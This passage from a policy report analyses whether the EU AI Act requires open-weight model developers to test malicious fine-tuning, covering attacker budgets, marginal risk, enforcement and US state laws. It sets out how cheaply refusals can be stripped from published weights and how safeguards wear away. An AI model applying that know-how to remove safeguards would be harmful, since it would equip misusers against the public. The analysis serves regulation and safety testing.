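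Some of this could be settled without a formal standard. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to assess new methods with help from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, and The Future Society recommends that the Office keep a register of methods that currently count as state of the art. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) more modestly proposes a model card template with a field for how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safety measures. A developer could fill in that field only after trying to bypass them.

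## What are the objections, and how strong an attacker should the test assume?

People who think malicious fine-tuning is a useful test may still oppose making it a legal duty. They can object to the test's cost and dangers, or say that the law would burden the wrong person. They can also argue that a new open-weight model changes little when similar ones are already available, or that the duty would in effect ban open release. A practical problem is that an attacker can always try for longer than the tester did.

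### The burden on small developers

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that broad standards of care and monitoring duties most burden developers who publish their weights, because these developers cannot see or control how others use the model. Companies that keep their weights private can comply more easily, so such laws favour them. A duty to run malicious fine-tuning tests could have a similar effect. A university group rarely has a biology red team or a secure computing cluster, and a seven-figure test could cost more than its model did.

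But Article 55 does not reach most such groups. The Commission estimates that a training run above the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a $1 million test would add at most about a tenth to that cost. Removing refusals costs almost nothing. De Gregorio also objects mainly to duties that apply after release, whereas a developer runs this test while it still has full control of the model. De Gregorio wants regulators to control specific high-risk capabilities, as shown by rigorous evaluation, instead of whole models. A rigorous evaluation of an open-weight model would have to include the capabilities that an attacker can bring out.

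The objection will become stronger if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same, because smaller organisations will then cross it. Good test data is also expensive. The AI Office could ease both problems by updating the threshold and sharing data with providers that cannot afford to produce their own.

### The danger of the test itself

A developer that trains its model on virology to see how dangerous it can become may create a model that no criminal has yet made, and somebody could then steal it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It also says that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights.

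If the developer publishes the original weights, stealing the fine-tuned model mainly saves attackers from having to repeat the training. If the developer keeps the original weights private, a thief could still steal those and remove the model's refusals with little effort, so the test gives the thief only the extra capability that came from the further training.

The developer can limit the risk of the test by stopping as soon as a version crosses the danger threshold, since it does not need to know how far past it the model could go. Skipping the test would avoid creating a dangerous copy that the developer could have guarded and deleted, but the developer might then publish weights that anyone could use to make one.

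### Blaming the misuser

A defender of open release can argue that a developer is not responsible when someone strips a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, just as the maker of a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing. De Gregorio adds that a rule requiring developers to prevent modification would be technically infeasible to follow, because the model runs on other people's machines.

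This is a good argument against holding developers liable for every misuse, but a duty to test only requires the developer to find out what its model could do in an attacker's hands. More than one person can also have a duty to prevent the same crime. For example, a pharmacist has to lock up the morphine even though a thief would be to blame for stealing it.

Blaming misusers also does little good when nobody can find or deter them. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, notes that people allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though its licence prohibited this.

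### Models that are already available

If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another may add little risk. Thinking Machines Lab relied partly on this argument when it released Inkling, noting that models at least as strong in dangerous fields were already public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, says that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

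This argument is about whether to release a model, and it does not remove the need for the test. A developer cannot show that its model would be no more dangerous than a rival after both are fine-tuned unless it has a good estimate of what fine-tuning does to each.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a related practice, in which companies relax their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They identify three conditions for this to leave the risk of misuse unchanged, and the same conditions apply to publishing weights:

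- Attackers must know about the existing model. A famous company's release may draw the attention of people who had never heard of an obscure rival.
- They must be able to switch to it easily. Two models with the same test scores may need very different hardware.
- The two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

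Williams and colleagues also warn that companies know little about their competitors' capabilities and safeguards. This matters less when the competitor's weights are public, because the developer can download the model and fine-tune it too. A comparison with another open-weight model is therefore more reliable than one with a closed model.

The argument is weaker for unintended harms. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, however many similar models exist. If each of two models independently had a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, releasing both rather than one would nearly double the chance of at least one escape.

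Thinking Machines Lab accepted that staying behind the most dangerous models was "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Some companies build the comparison into their rules. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if the catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that once two equally dangerous models are available, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other.

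Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Williams and colleagues describe the AI Act as ambiguous on whether a provider may judge safety risks relative to its competitors' models. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code of Practice as a vice-chair.

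### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator approves any open-weight model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available, with both fine-tuned. The danger level on a virology test is 60, and the best existing model scores 46. The next five releases score 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61. All five releases comply with the rule, but the public can now download a model above the danger level.

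In symbols, let C₀ be the starting score, Cₙ the score of the nth release and d the permitted increase. The rule requires

Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁ ≤ d

which guarantees only that

Cₙ ≤ C₀ + nd

This limit rises with every release. If ten companies each published two models a year, and each model was slightly better than the last, the five steps in the example would take three months.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can in this way hide a rise in absolute risk across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, saying that decisions to release open weights cannot depend on a comparison with earlier open releases.

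A fixed baseline solves the problem in the example. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Against a pre-AI baseline, small increases add up visibly in the result. The limit should also be absolute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

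However, if a company outside the regulator's reach publishes a model that scores 61, enforcing a fixed limit against a second such model may prevent very little. The marginal argument is right about that one decision, as long as the three conditions hold. But the first model must already be publicly available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies could count the models they expect from competitors, each might act recklessly because it assumed the others would.

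### Where testing should stop

A company could reasonably complain that it cannot comply with a duty to test malicious fine-tuning, because however much it does, a regulator could say that it should have done more. In explaining why defences wear away, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) stresses that the attacker chooses the data, the training method and the number of updates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that with enough data and training an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, and that testing every variation of an attack would take too much computing. Researchers do not yet know which variations a tester needs to try.

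The attacker's budget matters only up to a limit. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, notes that someone with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead. Wallace and colleagues also kept within such a limit when they chose their attacker.

For refusals, the limit can be much lower. An attacker can avoid them by starting from a base model, which has had no refusal training, and teaching it to follow instructions. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), this takes 500 to 2,560 processor-hours for standard open models, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as the paper's own harmful fine-tuning attacks. At $2 an hour, that is $1,000 to $5,100, compared with less than $4 for an attack. If an equally good base model is public, there is little point in testing whether refusals survive a $100,000 attack, because nobody would need to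 pay that much to avoid them. These costs would be higher for a very large model.

Below these limits, the tester can measure capability at several budgets. Let C(b) be the highest score the model reaches when the tester spends up to b, m the safety margin and T the danger threshold. The figure to look for is the smallest b at which

C(b) + m ≥ T

If $500 of fine-tuning pushes the model's scores past the threshold, almost anyone could make it dangerous. If it takes $5 million, the risk depends on whether anyone with that much money and the necessary skill would want to. If the scores level off well below the threshold, the tester has a fairly good reason to stop. If they are still rising, the tester needs to test further or leave a wider margin.

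### Three ways to set the budget

A tester can derive the budget from a **risk scenario**, as the Code of Practice does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes four kinds of attacker for such a scenario. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's. The tester should plan for the strongest attacker who might plausibly share a copy stripped of its safeguards with the others. The drawback, as under the Code, is that the provider can choose a weak attacker.

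A fixed **share of training compute**, such as 1 per cent, would prevent that, and the AI Office could calculate the amount from figures the provider already has to report. But the budget would grow with the model even though attackers' funds do not. At the processor-time prices assumed earlier, 1 per cent comes to about $140,000 for a model trained with 10^25 operations and $14 million for one trained with 10^27.

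The budget could also reflect what **known misuse actors** can afford. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the published attacks on refusals cost from a few dollars to a few hundred. But most of the people who post such models are not the ones a biosecurity agency worries about, and records of past misuse will not include the first group to attempt a catastrophe this way.

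The table applies the three methods to an imagined model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, its training would have cost about $56 million. The 1 per cent share and the dollar budgets in the other two rows are illustrative.

| Basis of the budget | Computing budget | Share of training compute | What the tester could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misuse actors | $10,000 | 0.02% | Remove refusals in several ways and do some short training on harmful text |
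| Share of training compute | $560,000 | 1% | Also train the model at length in one or two dangerous fields |
| Scenario with a professional team | $1 million | 1.8% | Also repeat the training with different methods and data |

The choice of budget can decide the result. Model B, from the imagined release under the Code, would have passed with only its refusals removed but failed after further training on biology. If that training cost $300,000, Model B would pass under the smallest budget and fail under the other two.

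The scenario is the best of the three bases for setting the attacker's budget because it concerns the people who might do harm. The cost of known attacks can set a minimum, and a share of training compute can serve as a check on providers who assume an implausibly weak attacker. The budget also has to cover data and staff, since an attacker with $1 million of computing and no biology data is a much smaller threat than one with both.

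The test should also consider future attackers, because the weights will stay public for years. If the cost of an attack halved every two years, one that cost $4 million at release would cost $1 million four years later. A test limited to what attackers can afford on release day would miss that attack.

### What follows from the result

Since no known method makes refusals permanent, critics can say that no open-weight model will ever pass and that the duty to test amounts to a ban. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, makes the broader case against restrictions, though it concerns American policy, not Article 55. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in support of the letter that open models should be free to flourish without "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes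 the letter's argument that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. By early August, 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI. Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported on the letter in late July.

But a model can pass the test without keeping its refusals. If the fine-tuned model stays below the danger threshold, with the margin added, attackers who remove its refusals still won't get the capability they need. OpenAI reached this kind of result with gpt-oss-120b and published the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same standard, allowing full release when the risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". However, the result holds only for the risk tested. A model that is no use to a bioterrorist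 may still be good at hacking, and a copy without refusals can write scams.

**If the model crosses the threshold as soon as its refusals are gone**, the developer cannot rely on those refusals to justify publishing it. The developer could remove the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, or restrict access. Developers have room to do more. *Open Technical Problems* looked at ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six reported at least some selection of training data for safety, but none reported training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages.

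**If the model crosses the threshold only after expensive training**, tamper resistance has a better chance of helping, because it only has to make the attack too expensive. In the example above, a defence that made the $300,000 training ten times as expensive would put it beyond a team with $1 million. The developer would have to show this by attacking the protected model with the full budget.

Restricted access can preserve some of the benefits of openness. CFG proposes releasing models in tiers based on demonstrated safety. For riskier models, it suggests limiting downloads to verified researchers, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do, or letting people work with a model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. A company can also let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access.

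Verified downloads are the weakest of these options, because one leak makes the model public. If 100 institutions each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Developers could instead keep part of the model on their own servers, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in small models.

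Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to learn more but does not make the final weights any safer. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, still argued in September 2026 that the published model posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review reporting.

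CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness. The critics are right that the public would never get the weights of those models, but the reason would be the danger the test found, which would exist even if nobody had tested for it.

The test result also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how well society can absorb the harm, for instance whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. *Open Technical Problems* notes that keeping a model closed can also do harm, by holding back science or concentrating power. Article 55 likewise treats evaluating a model and mitigating its risks as separate duties. A provider that tests its model thoroughly, finds a serious danger and publishes the weights anyway has met the first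 duty but probably breached the second.

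## What can the EU do once the weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the European Commission can still test the model, demand documents and fine the developer, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the AI Office, which has exercised the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If the AI Office does not act, national regulators cannot enforce those rules themselves, though they can use other laws.

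### Requesting documents and testing the model

*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For an open-weight model, this is the simplest way to learn whether the provider maliciously fine-tuned the model before release, and how hard it tried. The answer does nothing about copies in circulation, but it may be the best evidence that the provider neglected its duty.

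The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.

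With a closed model, evaluators depend on the provider for access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without the provider's cooperation or knowledge. It can remove the refusals, train the model on biology or hacking data, and compare the results with the provider's own report. Publishing the weights thus makes a provider's safety claims much easier for a regulator to check.

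The AI Office might still want things that only the provider has, such as versions saved before refusal training or a copy that the provider maliciously fine-tuned for its own tests. The Commission has a good argument that it can demand the fine-tuned copy, because its guidelines treat a provider's own later versions as part of the same model.

These articles don't stop officials from testing a public model informally, as university researchers do. But the Commission can order a provider to mitigate a risk only after a formal evaluation under Article 92, so an informal test would mainly help it decide whether to open one. Evaluators would also have to secure any dangerous copies of the model they make. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to protect sensitive information they receive through their appointment, but it doesn't mention such copies.

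### Orders to mitigate, withdraw or recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The first item does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing duty. If a provider skipped a malicious fine-tuning test that Article 55 required, the Commission apparently could not use that item to order the test. It could fine the provider, or run the test itself and order mitigation if the results were serious enough.

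Mitigation works well for a closed model because the company can change the model for every user at once. The provider of an open-weight model can add filters to its own service, publish a safer version or hold back the weights of its next model, but people who already have the old version can keep using it.

A recall has the same weakness. The Act defines recalls and withdrawals for AI systems, with no separate definitions for models. A recall is meant to get the product back, take it out of service or disable it, while a withdrawal is meant to stop further supply. Moonshot has no list of everyone who has a copy of K3 and no way to disable those copies.

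Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The Commission could tell Moonshot to delete its page there, but Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make Hugging Face delete copies that other users had uploaded. For that it would need another law, perhaps the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content, and it is unclear whether a model without refusals counts as illegal content.

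Even if every large platform cooperated, their deletions would only affect future downloads. That would still have some value, because a novice who cannot find a stripped copy on a mainstream site may give up, and few people have room for K3's 1.4 terabytes. But a determined group needs only one surviving copy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use, which leaves malicious individuals to the criminal law.

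A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose attackers would find a model useful for L months after its release, and would misuse it at a steady rate. The Commission acts after t months, and its order stops a share s of the misuse that would have followed. The order then prevents this share of the total:

s × (L − t) / L

If L is 24 months and t is 4, an order against a closed model, for which s is close to 1, prevents about 83 per cent of the misuse. If the weights are public and the order stops only a tenth of later misuse (s = 0.1), it prevents about 8 per cent of the total. These figures are invented, but s will be low for any popular open-weight model, and acting faster helps little when s is low. If the Commission stops the weights from being released, t is zero and s is close to 1. An assessment before release therefore matters much more for open weights than for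 a model the provider can switch off.

### Stopping a release in time

The implementing regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This was too late for K3, whose weights were already public.

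If a developer first offers its model through an interface, as Moonshot did with K3, the Commission could in principle let that service continue and forbid only the publication of the weights. But K3's weights followed about ten days after launch, and the full Model Report that the Code of Practice requires can arrive up to 15 business days after launch. To act before a developer released weights on that schedule, the AI Office would have to rely on an interim report or ask questions as soon as the provider notified it of the model.

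The Commission can also make a provider's own commitments to mitigate a risk binding. Article 93 allows this when the provider of a systemic-risk model offers them during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. For example, DeepSeek could offer its policy of documenting a safety margin before it publishes the weights of its most capable models. If the Commission made that commitment binding, breaking it would have legal consequences.

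### What a fine can achieve

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, or when a provider fails to answer requests properly, refuses access or fails to carry out measures under Article 93. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

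*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, which could include a start-up that gives its weights away, the maximum fine is €15 million. That is many times the cost of a $1 million fine-tuning test, so even a small company would save money by testing if it expected the Commission to enforce the duty. But it is less than the tens of millions of euros that a training run above the threshold costs. A company that had already spent that much and found its model dangerous might publish anyway and risk the fine.

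A fine doesn't remove any copies of the model, so its value lies in influencing how developers treat their next release. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct is ongoing, within five years of the day it stops. Each formal request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risk changes significantly, which might include the discovery of a much cheaper way to make a published model dangerous.

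### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, so this account is close to first-hand.

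Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They cover how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring make little sense for published weights, because anyone can download the model and the developer cannot monitor what people do with it on their own machines.

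MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received requests, though Euractiv gives that number only for the questions on copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says the security requests reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That fits poorly with Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which says most requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Neither article names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral or any other developer of large open-weight models as a recipient. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, among others, whether the Commission had contacted them, and got no immediate reply.

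Later steps have mostly concerned closed models and accidents. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The open letter sent to EU leaders that month also asked them to back the whole range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

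As of early December 2026, no publicly known request, evaluation, order or fine has concerned safeguards that people can remove from published weights. The Commission has not published the Article 55 questions, which may have touched on the subject. The subject is not new to the AI Office, which was already monitoring DeepSeek in January 2025, partly over misuse by malicious actors, according to an internal document described in *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

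### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives similar figures. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

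With the necessary hardware, a unit of this size could remove the refusals from every open-weight model above the threshold and run standard tests on the modified models. It could hardly repeat OpenAI's seven-figure experiment for each of them. Outside experts could do some of this work, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This approach is sensible when a regulator can correct its mistakes later, but it is riskier for open-weight models. An open-weight model that trails the best closed models by several months may get little attention until after its release, when the most effective remedy is no longer available.

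### Developers outside the EU

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply regardless of where a provider has its headquarters. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that a non-EU provider must appoint a representative, who checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and responds to the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could give the AI Office an early warning. However, Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so having a representative does not guarantee that a fine will be paid.

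If a developer does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and Euractiv reports that continued silence can lead to a fine. Collecting the fine is harder. Member states' courts can enforce the Commission's fines against assets in the EU, but a Chinese developer may have none there, and the Commission can't count on a Chinese court to help. The Commission could still block the company's paid services in Europe, which gives it more influence over a developer that wants European customers than over one that only publishes files.

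Some developers may already be ignoring simpler duties. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, that had published the required summary of its training data (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). This doesn't show that the others neglect safety testing, which is a separate duty.

Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 after judging the company's first response to its questions inadequate, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). The study describes DeepSeek as constrained in the West a year later, although its worldwide use had grown by 960 per cent. Banning a company's service can protect the personal data that users would have sent to it, but does much less against a dangerous capability in downloaded weights, which work without contacting the company.

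A developer might instead try to avoid the Act with a licence that excludes EU users. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines say that a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the Union normally counts as the model's provider if the company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company becomes the provider instead.

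For a systemic-risk model, that company would then have to do adversarial testing without having trained the model, and perhaps without access to the original data or earlier versions. An attacker in Europe would ignore the licence, and one elsewhere could remove the model's safeguards without breaching the clause on EU users and post a copy that Europeans can download.

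## How do other governments treat removable safeguards?

A model whose safeguards are removed outside the EU works just as well inside it, so the EU depends partly on what other governments require. California came closest to an express rule with a 2024 bill that would have required developers to consider what happens when others modify their models, but the governor vetoed it. The state laws that followed rely on disclosure, and neither California's nor New York's expressly requires developers to test altered versions of their models.

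### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024. The bill would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model, or a "covered model derivative", posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

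The developer also had to describe in detail how the procedure "assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The bill defined these modifications to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". A developer could not have argued, as a provider can under Article 55, that the law covered only the model as released.

Even so, SB 1047 did not say that the developer had to carry out the fine-tuning. A developer might have proposed testing a version of the model saved before refusal training and explained why that was enough. An earlier version of the bill left less room for this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

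The rules on release were stricter than the EU's in one respect. As reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), they prohibited a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them, but did not have to publish those details, which matters when they explain how to make a model more dangerous.

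The bill would have let developers open-source a covered model after safety tests, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a set of questions and answers about the bill. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

### Who would have answered for a fine-tuned copy

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one, with its own testing duties, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The blogger thezvi emphasised in *Guide to SB 1047* that anyone below those limits would have had almost no such duties. Someone who spent $200 to remove a model's refusals would therefore not have become a developer.

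At the processor prices assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so the limit on operations was harder to reach than the limit on cost. An attacker with $1 million would have fallen far short of both.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU's one-third rule gives almost the same threshold as California's, 3.3 × 10^25, but the two diverge for larger models. At 10^27 operations, the EU's threshold is 11 times as high as California's would have been. An earlier draft of SB 1047 also used a share of the original computation, apparently a quarter, and required developers to give modifiers the information they needed to work it out. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi wrote that this amounted to telling people the total "so we can divide by four". With a fixed number, the modifier doesn't need to find out how much computation the original developer used.

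The final text had an odd flaw in its definition of a derivative, which included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this covers fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and about $42 million and excludes all cheaper fine-tuning, including malicious fine-tuning. Unmodified copies would still have counted, as would copies whose weights somebody had edited without further training.

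The drafters probably carried the cost condition over from their definition of a covered model by mistake. Developers would still have had to consider cheap attacks in testing, because the definition of post-training modifications had no minimum cost. The prohibition on release also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", and a model whose refusals can be removed for $200 arguably enables whatever the modified copy does. But a developer in court would certainly have cited the cost condition.

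### The state laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, which Newsom approved in September 2025, mostly requires companies to explain what they do.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and reviews them before deployment. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,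 or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 does not mention derivatives or removed safeguards. Its computation threshold counts fine-tuning by the developer but not by others, and the framework it requires has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights.

Arguably, a large developer still has to consider what others will do to its model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights well. The developer's assessment has to address foreseeable risks from deployment, and it is foreseeable that people will remove the refusals. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published its weights and reported a low risk only because the released version refused dangerous requests could violate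 that rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

That falls well short of requiring developers to test their models with malicious fine-tuning. A developer could comply with SB 53 by disclosing that it had tested only the released version and had not measured what an attacker could achieve.

One exclusion in SB 53 bears on marginal risk because it lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model that gives the same answers. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next on the grounds that the information is already available. The exclusion does not settle how to treat other kinds of help, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

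New York's RAISE Act copies most of these definitions. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm briefing. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

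New York's RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. The developer of an open-weight model could use this to blame whoever removed the safeguards from a copy. That argument would not excuse the developer from publishing its framework or reporting truthfully, because those duties do not depend on who caused the harm. The state's new AI office can also consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask developers of open-weight models how they tested for tampering without new legislation.

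Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

For now, the California and New York laws may not cover any of the best-known open-weight models, because their threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's. Because of the revenue limit, a start-up that published a model above that threshold would also have to disclose only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and not its risk assessments. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

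### Washington's position

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. It recommended that the government not restrict them at that time, but monitor the evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA based this advice on the marginal risk of open weights in 2024, compared with closed models and existing technology, and did not conclude that open weights would stay safe as models improved.

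US federal policy was still largely voluntary in the autumn of 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

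Three bills would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as differing mainly in who does the testing and how binding the standards are.

| Bill | Who would test | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
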